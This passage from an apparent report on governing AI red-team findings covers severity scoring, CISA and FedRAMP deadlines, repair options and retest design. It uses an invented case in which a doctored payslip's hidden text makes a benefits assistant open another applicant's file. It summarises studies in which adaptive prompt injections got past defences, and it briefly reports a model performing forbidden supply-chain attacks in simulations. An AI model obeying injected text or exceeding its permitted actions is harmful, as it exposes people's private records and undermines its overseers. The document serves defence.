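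A CVSS score normally applies to a flaw in a particular version of a product, but the payslip leak depends on both the rented model and the assistant's permissions. If the developer updated the model, the attack's success rate could change while the recorded score stayed the same.

### Schemes made for AI

AIVSS, OWASP's scoring system for AI agents, is at version 0.8. It starts from the CVSS score and adds an uplift for features of the agent that could make an attack worse:

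uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of ten factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

Each of the ten factors scores 0, 0.5 or 1. The benefits assistant might score 1 for taking instructions in ordinary language, for varying its output, and for keeping documents from one claim to the next. It might score 0.5 each for its tools, its use of context, its partly traceable decisions, and acting alone, since it opens files by itself but cannot send letters. It would score 0 for switching identities, working with other agents and modifying itself. The total is 5.

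The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already use the weakness, 0.97 if someone has a working demonstration, and 0.5 if the weakness is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak protection, 0.83 for partial and 0.67 for strong. With a CVSS score of 5.3 and weak protection, the payslip attack scores 7.6. If the agency counts the caseworkers' review as partial protection, the score drops to 6.3. If the CVSS score is 7.1 instead, the attack scores 8.5 with weak protection and 7.1 with partial protection. A scorer could therefore justify anything from a Medium of 6.3 to a High of 8.5.

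The advice that comes with the score may be more useful than the number. When most of a score comes from the uplift, OWASP recommends restricting the agent rather than focusing on the technical flaw. In one of its examples, an attacker gradually shifts an assistant's goal over several sessions. This attack scores 2.1 under CVSS, and AIVSS raises it to 7.1. For the payslip attack, following the advice would mean limiting which files the assistant can open.

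AIVSS has problems as a way to set deadlines. All ten of OWASP's worked examples score High or Critical, although their CVSS scores range from Low to Critical. OWASP assumed weak protection in these examples, so real scores should often be lower, but a scheme that rates nearly everything urgent doesn't help an agency decide what to repair first. Unpredictable behaviour also raises the score. If the assistant were fully predictable and the payslip worked every time, the score would fall from 7.6 to 7.1, which seems backwards.

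OWASP warns users not to average the scores or use decimals to rank findings within the same band. It calls the 0.67 floor provisional and is developing a decision tree to use alongside the scores.

Microsoft sorts reports of AI vulnerabilities by type and rates them in words rather than with a formula. Its classification separates attacks that manipulate individual replies, attacks that alter the model itself, and attacks that infer private information, such as training data. The payslip attack would belong to the first type. With word ratings, readers are at least not led to think that a 7.6 is measurably worse than a 7.1. But Microsoft designed the classification for reports about its own products, so a benefits agency would have to add its own definitions of harm to applicants.

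### CISA's directive of June 2026

On 10 June 2026 CISA, the US agency for civilian cybersecurity, based federal deadlines on four yes-or-no questions. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) is a binding order to civilian executive agencies. It does not cover national security systems or certain military and intelligence systems. The questions are:

1. Can untrusted people reach the system over a public network?
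2. Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that attackers have already used?
3. Can an attacker reliably automate every step needed to exploit it?
4. Does it give the attacker total control of the system, or only partial control?

CISA publishes the answers to the last three for every flaw on the public CVE list. Each agency has to work out for itself which systems are exposed.

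The four answers produce 16 combinations. The table condenses the full list in CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*. "Check" means the agency must also investigate whether someone has already broken in.

| | Partial control, not automatable | Total control, not automatable | Partial control, automatable | Total control, automatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not in catalogue, not exposed | Next upgrade | Next upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |
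| Not in catalogue, exposed | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| In catalogue, not exposed | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and check |
| In catalogue, exposed | 14 days | 3 days and check | 3 days | 3 days and check |

Vendor summaries can be wrong about the details. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) puts every catalogued flaw that gives total control in the class that requires a fix within three days and a check, but CERT/CC's table allows 14 days for these flaws if the system is not exposed and attackers cannot automate the attack.

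Very few flaws should need the shortest deadline. Tenable reports that when CISA tried the scheme at one large agency, about 1% of cases had a three-day deadline and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Keeping the three-day deadline rare seems to be the directive's best idea, because staff are more likely to take it seriously if they rarely see it.

#### The check for compromise

A patch does not remove an intruder who is already inside the system. For the most dangerous flaws, CISA (2026) therefore requires agencies to check whether anyone compromised the system before it was patched.

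Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* describes the recommended steps, timed from when CISA adds a flaw to the catalogue. Within two hours, the agency decides whether the case needs a check. Over the rest of the first day, staff start by saving evidence, especially anything that switching off the machine would erase, because a hurried repair can destroy the evidence of a break-in. They then apply the patch and begin containing the affected systems. They analyse the evidence on the second day and finish a report by the end of the third.

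#### When it takes effect and what it leaves open

Agencies had to start updating their policies at once and their repair processes within 60 days, according to GovCIO Media's *CISA Overhauls Federal Cyber Risk Model With New Directive*. They must meet the deadlines in the table from 7 December 2026.

*CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, calls these deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". It points out that CISA's guidance does not cover flaws that have no patch, or flaws that attackers are exploiting but CISA has not yet catalogued. Agencies that have severe difficulty applying a patch must contact CISA.

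The four questions also leave out what a system is for. If the four answers match, the table sets the same deadline for a flaw in a canteen's menu page as for the same flaw in a hospital's patient records. But CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, told an industry event that the real measure of a cyber catastrophe is its effect on people's lives, GovCIO Media reports.

### FedRAMP's deadlines

Cloud providers that serve the US government have had simpler deadlines. FedRAMP gave them 30 days to mitigate a high-risk vulnerability, 90 days for a moderate one and 180 days for a low one, counted "from date of discovery". If the vulnerability was in CISA's catalogue, CISA's date applied instead.

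CISA's directive superseded FedRAMP's proposal to keep these deadlines for providers outside its newer scheme. In a notice of 16 June, FedRAMP (2026) said the newer scheme would become mandatory for all providers on 7 December 2026, about six months earlier than planned. Providers that miss the date can keep their certification until 7 March 2027 under a corrective action plan, which includes telling every agency. After that, FedRAMP will revoke it.

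Under the newer scheme, deadlines depend on the possible harm, whether attackers can reach the flaw from the internet, and how likely they are to exploit it. Unless a provider has evidence otherwise, it must assume that attackers can automate an exploit. A provider can also reduce a risk instead of removing it, for example by blocking access to the flaw from the internet, and a full repair may then no longer be necessary.

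### Applying these deadlines to an AI finding

CISA and FedRAMP wrote these rules for software vulnerabilities, and neither set of deadlines automatically covers a red team's finding about an AI system's behaviour. An agency could still borrow them. For the payslip attack, it would get very different answers:

| Scheme | Reading of the payslip attack | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP's older deadlines | Moderate, from a CVSS score of 5.3 | 90 days |
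| FedRAMP's older deadlines | High, from a CVSS score of 7.1 or an AIVSS score of 7.6 | 30 days |
| CISA's table | Exposed, automatable, partial control, no known use | 14 days |
| CISA's table | The same, but someone has used it on the live service | 3 days |

CISA's question about exposure works well for AI, since anyone who can open a claim can upload a payslip. Its question about automation also works well, because a script could keep uploading the payslip until a diagnosis reached a draft. FedRAMP's rule of assuming an attack can be automated is a sensible default here.

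The catalogue lists flaws in products that many organisations use, so it will almost never include a weakness in one agency's instructions and permissions, however often attackers exploit it. Instead of relying on the catalogue, the agency should check its own logs and ask the developer and other agencies that rent the model whether they have seen the attack.

The question about control also needs changing, and a better one would be whether the failure could seriously harm a person. In CERT/CC's definitions, "partial" control includes a flaw that gives an attacker a low random chance of total control, one of the few places where software rules allow for an attack that works only sometimes. Exposing one record also counts as partial, even if it contains the new address of a woman hiding from a former partner. The payslip attack could seriously harm a person, so it would be treated as total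 control in CISA's table and have a three-day deadline.

Three days is rarely enough to repair and retest an AI system, but it is usually enough to contain the problem, so the agency should set two deadlines. Within three days, it has to stop the weakness from doing serious harm, for instance by switching off the assistant's case-file search. The remaining weakness then counts as partial, and CISA's table allows 14 days in total for the repair. Inside Privacy notes that the directive's deadlines change with the facts, such as when an agency takes a system off the internet, so this approach follows the directive's logic.

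Failures without an attacker need a different measure. The agency could rank them by how many people they affect and how quickly staff can correct the harm. If applicants send 3,000 poor scans a month and 1% lead to a wrongly stopped payment, 30 people lose money every month, which might make the scans more urgent than the payslip.

### What any deadline has to settle

When the deadline starts running can matter more than the number of days allowed. FedRAMP counts from discovery, CISA's guidance counts from the vulnerability's entry in CISA's catalogue, and a contract might count from delivery of the final report. For red team findings, the fairest starting point is when the testers reproduce the failure, because by then the agency knows about it. If the clock started with the report, the agency could gain weeks by asking for another draft. The agency also needs a limit on the time staff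 spend confirming a finding. FedRAMP's proposal recommended that providers in the newer scheme evaluate vulnerabilities within two to seven days, depending on the system's sensitivity.

Temporary protection should extend the deadline but not remove it. Otherwise, an emergency measure can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Switching off the case-file search should qualify for an extension because it stops every payslip, whatever its wording, from opening a second file. Adding a filter should not, because new wording may get past it.

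The manager who runs the assistant should not be able to extend the deadline, since that manager has the most to gain from a delay. At the benefits agency, the official who accepts the residual risk could grant one written extension that states a reason and a new date. If the containment has stopped working, no one should extend the deadline.

OMB sets no deadline for suspending a system that performs badly, so the agency could agree on two triggers beforehand. It would suspend the affected function if staff could not contain a serious weakness within three days, or if they found that someone had used the weakness against a real applicant. Usually only one function has to stop, and shutting down the whole assistant over a fault in its search would serve applicants badly.

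Caseworkers and the developer need to know about a finding early, because caseworkers may be able to spot the attack and the developer may have to help with the repair. Other agencies that rent the same model should hear about it once the details can no longer help an attacker. If a real person's record has leaked, the law may set a separate deadline for notification. Under the GDPR, an organisation generally has 72 hours after learning of a breach to tell the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

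### Laws that reward finding and fixing problems

Under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, the state's attorney general must send an organisation a notice and wait 60 days before suing it. The organisation avoids the lawsuit if it fixes the violation in that time, documents how, and changes its policies to prevent a repeat.

This deadline applies to legal violations, not technical weaknesses. It starts when the attorney general sends written notice, so a weakness that testers found a year earlier has no deadline until then. Many of the Act's bans also depend on intent, for example to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage self-harm, so an accidental leak through a doctored payslip probably would not violate the Act.

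The Act also offers a defence to an organisation that discovers its own violation through testing, including red team testing. Without this defence, an organisation might avoid testing because a written finding could be used as evidence against it. But the defence sets no deadline for fixing the violation. A better version would protect organisations only if they also fixed what they found within a reasonable time.

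Colorado's original AI law of 2024 gave organisations a defence if they discovered and cured the violation and also followed a recognised risk management framework. Colorado has since replaced that law with a narrower one, so deployers can't assume the old defence still applies.

### Whether organisations meet their deadlines

Most organisations are slow to repair even the flaws that attackers are known to use. According to Tenable, Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue in 2025, down from 38% the year before. Heaton (2026) adds in *Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it* that the median repair time rose from 32 days to 43. That is about three times CISA's 14-day deadline.

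These figures cover organisations in general, most of which CISA has no authority over, so they do not show how well federal agencies did. Agencies already had deadlines under CISA's previous directive, generally 14 days for newer flaws. But SecurityWeek reports that they only had to report their progress and faced no penalty for being late. FedRAMP's threat to revoke certification is much stronger, and the months after 7 March 2027 should show whether FedRAMP is willing to carry it out.

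The delays probably come from the volume of repairs as well as from neglect. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) describes growth from 73 million to 473 million repair events and argues that people can no longer keep up by hand. Qualys has an interest in that conclusion because it sells tools that automate this work, but a more than sixfold increase would strain any team.

Attackers have also become faster. Heaton cites Checkmarx, another security vendor, as finding that the median time from a flaw's disclosure to its first use fell from 840 days in 2018 to under two days now. An organisation could therefore meet a three-day deadline and still be too late. CISA sometimes sets similarly short deadlines. *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on a Tuesday in October that agencies had until that Thursday to deal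 with flaws in PHP, a programming language used on many websites.

It is hard to say whether AI findings would do better or worse. No vendor will publish a patch for the benefits assistant's permissions, so the agency's engineers have to design the repair themselves, but they control those permissions and don't have to wait for anyone. Military red team findings that stayed open for years suggest that the bigger danger is having nobody responsible for the repair.

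Some older deadlines were at least as short as the newer ones. CISA's *Remediate Vulnerabilities for Internet-Accessible Systems* recommended fixing critical flaws within 15 calendar days of initial detection. The newer directive mostly changes which flaws get a short deadline. This may help more than shortening every deadline, because organisations already miss so many.

### An illustrative timeline for the payslip finding

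The dates and events below are invented. In this example, the three-week exercise starts on Monday 1 March 2027, and the agency has adopted the deadlines of three days for containment and 14 days for repair.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| Thursday 11 March | A tester finds the leak, and the team reproduces it in six of 50 runs. Both clocks start. The testers phone the agency's contact that afternoon, because the live assistant has the same permissions. |
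| Friday 12 March | Engineers copy the live logs, then switch off the live assistant's case-file search. Caseworkers look up files themselves. The agency tells the developer. |
| Sunday 14 March | The containment deadline passes. The agency met it two days early. |
| Monday 15 March | Engineers finish searching six months of logs for claims in which the assistant opened someone else's file. They find none. |
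| Thursday 18 March | In the test copy, engineers restrict the assistant to the file of the applicant whose claim it is handling. |
| Tuesday 23 March | The testers attack the repaired copy, using new wordings as well as the original payslip. No attack opens a second file. |
| Thursday 25 March | The repair goes live on the last day of the 14-day window, and the search comes back on. |
| Monday 10 May | The agency reviews the developer's progress on making the model more resistant to hidden instructions. |

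The log search on 12 to 15 March is the agency's version of CISA's check for compromise. Engineers look for wrongly opened files rather than leaked diagnoses because the assistant opened the wrong file more often in the test, and a search for leaks alone would miss most of the attempts. If they find nothing, that is reassuring only for the six months the logs cover.

If the search had found a real case, the agency would have suspended the function, told the privacy officer and started any legal notifications. The deadline for the permission change would also have dropped from 14 days to three.

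If the engineers had needed more time, the official responsible for the residual risk could have extended the repair deadline once, perhaps to 8 April. The search would have stayed off until the repair passed its retest, so the delay would have slowed caseworkers down without putting applicants' records at risk.

The review on 10 May is only a progress check, because that part of the repair depends on the developer's model. The official signs for the remaining risk and records why it is acceptable. The main reason is that the assistant can no longer open a second applicant's file.

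If the agency had instead counted 14 days from the final report, delivered on Friday 9 April, the repair would have been due on 23 April. The agency could then have left the live search open for six weeks after its testers showed how to misuse it.

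## Repairing an AI system and testing the repair

In the example timeline, the benefits agency first switched off the assistant's case-file search and later limited the assistant to one applicant's file. The agency had several other options, but most would have only partly fixed the leak.

### Eight kinds of repair

The times below are rough estimates for an agency that built its own assistant on a rented model.

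| Repair | Time | What it stops | Side effects | Needs the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a permission or tool | Hours | Every attack that depends on that tool | Staff do the work by hand | No |
| Separate data by user | Days or weeks | Leaks from one applicant's file to another's letter | Tasks that need two files become harder | No |
| Add human approval | Days | Harm that a reviewer can recognise | Delays, and tired reviewers | No |
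| Change the instructions | Hours | Some honest mistakes and known attacks | Replies to other requests may change | No |
| Add a filter | Days | Attacks similar to known ones | Some honest documents get blocked | No, though the developer may offer one |
| Retrain the model | Weeks or months | Many attacks, but not all | The model may refuse more or behave differently elsewhere | Usually |
| Change the model | Days or weeks | Depends on the new model | Earlier test results no longer apply | Only to supply the new one |
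| Withdraw the feature | Hours | Everything that reaches the system through it | Applicants wait longer | No |

An agency that bought a finished assistant would need its vendor's help with most of these.

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) explain why some repairs are more reliable than others. Instructions and training make a model harder to fool but can't guarantee that it won't be fooled. Filters can't guarantee safety either, though they force an attacker to fool two systems instead of one. Human approval works in theory, but overloaded reviewers may approve harmful actions. The researchers have more confidence in limiting what a system can do after it reads text from an untrusted source, so that the text can't trigger a harmful action even if it fools the model.

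Changing the instructions can still be a good repair when nobody is trying to get round them. For example, if a blurred scan leads the assistant to recommend stopping a payment, the agency can tell it to ask for a new photograph when it cannot read a page.

Replacing a system's model can make the system more vulnerable to attack. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), AI attackers tried to make each of seven models take an action unrelated to the user's request in 100 scenarios. With up to 150 tries per scenario, the strongest attacker failed in 87% of scenarios against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 5% against Kimi K3 and 1% against GLM-5.3. The last two have downloadable weights, and an agency that switched to one of them to save money could undo the repairs it had made over the previous year.

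### Choosing repairs for the payslip finding

Switching off the case-file search is a good temporary repair because engineers can do it in an afternoon without the developer's help. Applicants wait a little longer but are otherwise unaffected.

Engineers should still check that the search is off. In June 2026 OpenAI added a Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT that disables live browsing and some other features so that attackers cannot use them to steal data (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*). By November, researchers had bypassed it through a flaw in how ChatGPT previewed web content (The Hacker News, 2026, *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction*). OpenAI has since patched the flaw. At the agency, an old link between the assistant and the case files could similarly let the assistant reach those files after the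 search is turned off.

The lasting repair is to separate the data by applicant. When a caseworker opens a claim, ordinary software gives the assistant access to that claim's file only. A doctored payslip may still cause the model to request another file, but the software blocks the request because the claim numbers do not match. The check compares only those numbers, so the wording of the payslip cannot affect it.

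This repair interferes with couples' claims, where the assistant may legitimately need both partners' files. The agency could let caseworkers link two files, but the link has to end when the couple separates. Otherwise, a former partner's payslip might still cause the assistant to fetch the other person's new address.

A second human approval would add little, because the leaked diagnosis appeared where caseworkers expect medical details. Showing caseworkers which files the assistant had opened for each draft would help more.

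For the next version, the agency could go further and use separate models to read documents and act on them. In one design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe, a model with no tools reads the untrusted document and passes on only an answer in a fixed form, such as a number. The model that can open files never sees the document's text. This would work well for payslips but badly for doctors' letters, whose meaning rarely fits into a number. It also would not stop an applicant from giving a false number.

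### Why blocking the reported attack is not enough

A filter that recognised only the payslip's original wording would leave the weakness open. Perplexity had a similar problem with its AI browser, Comet. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes how text on a web page could take control of Comet's assistant. Both work for Brave, which makes a competing browser. Brave reported the weakness on 25 July 2025 and Perplexity had a first fix in place two days later, according to Swipe Insight. A retest the next day showed that the fix was incomplete. The Decoder's *Brave discovers a security flaw in Perplexity's Comet browser* reports that Perplexity issued further updates, but that Brave said these had not fully solved the problem either.

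*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

Each kind of defence tested did badly. Two defences that add instructions to the model allowed as few as 1% of attacks from a fixed list, but more than 95% of adaptive attacks. A defence that trains the model on known attacks allowed 2% of the fixed attacks and 96% of the adaptive ones. Three of the four filters let through more than 90%, and the best let through 71%. A defence that runs a hidden second check failed 76% of the time, and 95% when the attackers knew how it worked.

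Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a great deal of computing power and did not try to measure how much an attacker would need. They mostly tested each defence alone, although the attacks also got past combined filters. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. For the benefits agency, the most important limit of these results is that none of the 12 defences worked by taking away a permission.

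*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) later found a smaller gap. The highest attack success rate, averaged over several defences on a small model, rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. The size of the gap depends on the model, the defence and the attacker, but a test with fixed attacks would have been misleading in both cases.

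Defences outside the model have done better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from nine set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that worked was ordinary program code that checked each reply before the user saw it, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. The agency could not simply copy this check, because the word "asthma" looks the same whether or not it is in the right letter.

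Limiting permissions is closer to what the agency needs. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites results reported by the developers of Progent, a tool that enforces an agent's permissions from outside the model. They report that adaptive attacks succeeded only about 0.5% to 4.2% of the time and that the agent remained useful. The developers aimed their attacks at the step where Progent uses a language model to update its permissions, which the agency's comparison of claim numbers doesn't have.

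A repair can also become less effective as attackers improve. When Kurakin and colleagues used Gemini 3.8 Flash as the attacker, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios. It resisted in 87 when they used Gemini 4 Argon to attack itself, and in 66 when they raised the limit from 150 tries to 320. They had switched off Google's protections outside the model, so the full product should do better. But an agency that retested a repair with last year's attack tools could easily get a perfect score even if newer tools could defeat the repair.

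### NIST's proof about guardrails

In 2026 NIST published *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, in which one of its scientists argues mathematically that no fixed set of rules can stop every harmful prompt (Vassilev, 2026). The argument extends Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which showed that a finite set of mathematical rules cannot prove every true mathematical statement.

Vassilev begins with an idealised system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. Its owner's policy makes some prompts unacceptable. The number of unacceptable prompts is infinite, because anyone can lengthen one by adding harmless text. The guardrails act as a checker that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof the checker can verify.

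The proof then has four steps:

1. Choose a large number n, and consider the statement "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than n bits".
2. There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many unacceptable prompts, the statement must be true of some of them.
3. Suppose the checker could verify the statement for one of these prompts. Someone could then write a program that goes through every prompt and every possible proof until the checker accepts one, and outputs that prompt.
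4. This program would be short. Apart from a fixed part, it only has to store n, and a number as large as a million takes just 20 bits. A program much shorter than n bits would therefore output a prompt that no such program can output, which is a contradiction. So the checker can never verify the statement, although it is true.

Vassilev concludes that some harmful prompts will get past any policy. This last step seems weaker than the others, because what the checker cannot prove is a fact about the length of a program, and a filter can block a prompt without knowing that fact. For example, a filter that blocked every prompt would be useless, but it would let no harmful prompts through.

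Real systems limit the length of prompts, so the set of possible prompts is finite. Vassilev has a second version of the theorem for this case. Someone could in principle check every prompt in a finite set, but Vassilev points out that there are not enough resources on Earth to do so. This practical argument is probably more useful to a deployer than either version of the theorem. People can phrase a harmful request in far more ways than anyone can write rules for.

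The paper applies its result to all guardrails, including those that restrict tools. But its examples involve judging the meaning of ambiguous text, and the agency's comparison of claim numbers does not require that.

Repairs can still help despite the proof, which gives attackers no method for finding the prompts that get through. A prompt that got past the old rules may also fail against new ones. NIST recommends that organisations keep looking for new attacks, update their guardrails, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack works. The aim is to make attacks require more resources than attackers have.

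### Repairs that worked

The fastest well-documented repair was to ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two weaknesses that CAISI found in July 2025. Under some conditions, an attacker could have controlled the computer that the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI's testers first thought that other protections made the weaknesses useless to an attacker, but when they combined the weaknesses with an attack on the agent itself, they succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses within one business day of CAISI reporting them.

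This speed was probably possible because the weaknesses were partly in ordinary software and OpenAI controlled the whole product. A benefits agency that had to wait for its developer could rarely repair its system in a day, except by switching something off.

OpenAI's work with the UK AI Security Institute took longer and was more like a series of retests. From May 2025 the institute attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked again. The two teams met about once a week through the summer. The institute submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, which led to changes in the product's software, OpenAI's policy enforcement, and the training of its filters. By the end, some attacks still worked against the whole system, but finding one took sophisticated techniques and triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have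 banned the attacker before they succeeded.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives a good example of repairing the cause of a failure. Government testers found a way to disguise harmful conversations so that Anthropic's filters missed them. Anthropic restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack, rather than teaching the filters to recognise that one disguise. It made narrower patches for other findings.

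Both accounts come from companies describing their own success. NIST, which includes CAISI, also refers to concrete security improvements from the work. However, neither company published an attack success rate for its repaired products, so outsiders cannot tell how much safer they became.

Developers also run rounds of attack and repair while they train a model. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes an automated attacker that found a new class of attack on the company's browser agent. OpenAI retrained the agent's model against such attacks, strengthened the surrounding safeguards and sent the update to all users. OpenAI also said that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

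OpenAI's later system, GPT-Red, trains an attacking model and several defending models at the same time. The attacker earns a reward when a valid attack succeeds, and a defender earns one when it resists an attack and still completes its original task. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) found in *GPT-Red* that the attacker often settled on a narrow set of attacks when it faced a single defender, but had to look for each defender's weaknesses when it faced several.

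OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. On the company's hardest test of attacks made directly in the chat, the new model failed a sixth as often as the best model from four months earlier, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026). One class of attack worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports that the model's ordinary abilities did not suffer and that the improvement did not come from refusing legitimate requests.

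How well the repair seems to have worked depends on the attacks used to test it. GPT-5.6 resisted every human-written attack from an earlier public competition, so OpenAI would have found no failures if it had tested only with those. Wallace and colleagues also ran harder tests, using attacks and whole types of task that they had kept out of the training. On these, resistance ranged from a little over 50% to 89%, though grading errors account for some of the failures.

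### The retest

A retest should include attacks that the engineers have never seen. If they know in advance how the retest attacks are worded, they can tune a filter to catch those wordings and little else, even without meaning to.

The agency should also decide what counts as a pass before anyone runs a test. By the end of a two-week repair, nearly everyone involved will want the search back on, and a single odd failure will be easy to explain away. For the payslip finding, the plan might look like this:

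| Test | Amount | The repair passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Original payslip | 100 runs | The assistant opens no second file |
| New variations, including other wordings, file types and languages | 40 versions, 10 runs each | The same |
| Fresh attackers who know how the repair works | Two people for two days | The same |
| Ordinary documents | The 300 from the main exercise | No more than 10 drafts that were usable before become unusable |
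| Couples' claims | 30 invented couples | Caseworkers can complete all 30, and no link survives a separation |

This repair fails the test if even one attack opens a file, because software that compares two claim numbers should never let the wrong one through. A filter or a retrained model can't realistically be expected to stop every attack, so the agency would have to set a maximum success rate for attacks, based on the harm they could cause and the number of tries an attacker could make.

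The testers should record blocked attempts as well as successful ones. Suppose the assistant requests a second applicant's file in 28 of the 100 runs and the software refuses every time. The repair has passed, but the model is about as easy to fool as it was before, when it opened the wrong file in 30% of runs. The agency should tell the developer this. It can also set up an alert for refused requests on the live system, since legitimate documents should rarely trigger one.

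The fresh attackers could come from another agency or from a firm that took no part in the main exercise. The original testers know the system well, but they may keep returning to ideas that have already worked. Nasr and colleagues recommend telling human attackers about every defence in the system. This also saves time when the attackers have only two days.

The retest should also include automated attackers, though the evidence on whether they outperform people is mixed. On one set of tasks in 2025, an automated attack succeeded in 69% of cases, while people collectively succeeded in all of them. In OpenAI's later comparison on different tasks, the automated attacker GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

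The ordinary documents are used to check whether the repair has damaged the system's normal function. Drafts vary from run to run, so engineers should first put the 300 documents through the unrepaired copy twice and count how many drafts become unusable by chance. If eight do, a limit of ten is too strict. The testers should also rerun attacks that succeeded on the other goals, because repairing one weakness can create another.

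If the repair fails, the search stays off and the engineers receive the attack that worked. The next retest needs a new set of variations, because the engineers have seen one of the old ones and will probably ask about the rest. Once a repair passes and is deployed, a tester can make one last harmless check on the live system by trying to reach one invented applicant's file from another invented applicant's claim.

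### Who may accept the remaining risk

After the payslip repair, hidden text can still influence the model. It might change the income figure in a draft or add a false sentence about the applicant making the claim. Someone has to decide whether the agency can accept that risk.

Only an official who answers for the whole service and can withdraw the feature should accept the risk. An official without that power would only be signing for someone else's decision. At the benefits agency, this could be the head of the benefits service, or the agency's chief executive if a failure could put a person in physical danger. It should not be the manager who runs the assistant. The developer cannot accept the risk either, because its customers and their applicants would suffer the harm. The testers should give their opinion in writing but leave the decision to the official.

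The official cannot accept every risk. Accepting a risk does not release an agency from its duties under privacy law, and a federal agency has to stop using a high-impact system if it cannot properly reduce the system's risks. The applicants who bear the risk have no say in the decision, so the official should consider whether they would find the decision reasonable if they knew about it. The claimants on the red team could help the official judge this.

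The official needs a short record that someone outside the project could understand. For the payslip it might read:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Remaining weakness | Hidden text in a document can still alter a draft about the same applicant |
| Possible harm | A wrong payment or a false statement in a letter |
| Evidence | 28 of 100 runs followed the hidden instruction; the software refused all 28 requests for a second file |
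| Not tested | Handwritten documents, and attackers with help from staff |
| Protection in place | One file per claim, an alert for refused requests, and a caseworker's check of the income figure against the payslip |
| Rejected alternative | Stopping the assistant from reading payslips, which would add an estimated nine days to each claim |
| Testers' opinion | Attached in full, including any disagreement |
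| Ends | 30 September 2027, or at once if the model or permissions change, or if someone uses the weakness on the live service |
| Accepted by | Name, post, date and signature |

The end date forces somebody to review the decision. Without one, a risk that an official accepted for six months could still be there years later, after that official had left and everyone else had forgotten why it seemed acceptable.

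## Whether once a year is often enough

On a yearly schedule, the red team would return to the benefits agency in March 2028. By then the developer may have replaced the model several times, and the agency's engineers will have changed the assistant's instructions, filters and tools. The official's acceptance of the remaining payslip risk ends as soon as the model or permissions change, so the agency could need new evidence months before the testers are due.

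### What a yearly date is good for

A yearly exercise is easy to plan. The agency can budget for it, book good testers ahead and give its engineers time to build the copy. A single three-week visit also gives the testers time to learn the system. In the example, a tester found the payslip leak on the ninth day. If the agency had split the same three weeks into four visits, each would have lasted less than four days, and the testers would have spent part of every visit catching up on what had changed.

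A fixed date also makes it obvious when an organisation has skipped the exercise. If the deadline is 31 March, anyone can check on 1 April whether the organisation met it. A manager who fears the results can avoid a test required only "after a significant change" by calling every change minor.

Comparing one year's results with the next year's has limited use. Suppose an attack on the income figure works in 6 of 50 runs in 2027 and 1 of 50 in 2028. Even if the assistant were no more resistant than before, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in nine. More runs would solve that problem, but repeating last year's attacks would still not measure resistance to new ones. The agency should rerun the old attacks for comparison and report the results of new attacks separately.

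### How quickly models and attackers improve

The main argument against a yearly exercise is that its results go out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September, and the company launched GPT-6.2 Astra about 11 weeks later. An agency that adopted new models at that pace would use four or five between exercises, but its testers would have attacked only one.

A newer model can also behave worse. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber filters off, carried out forbidden attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. In 2025 AISI found that differences in models' general ability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in their resistance to attack.

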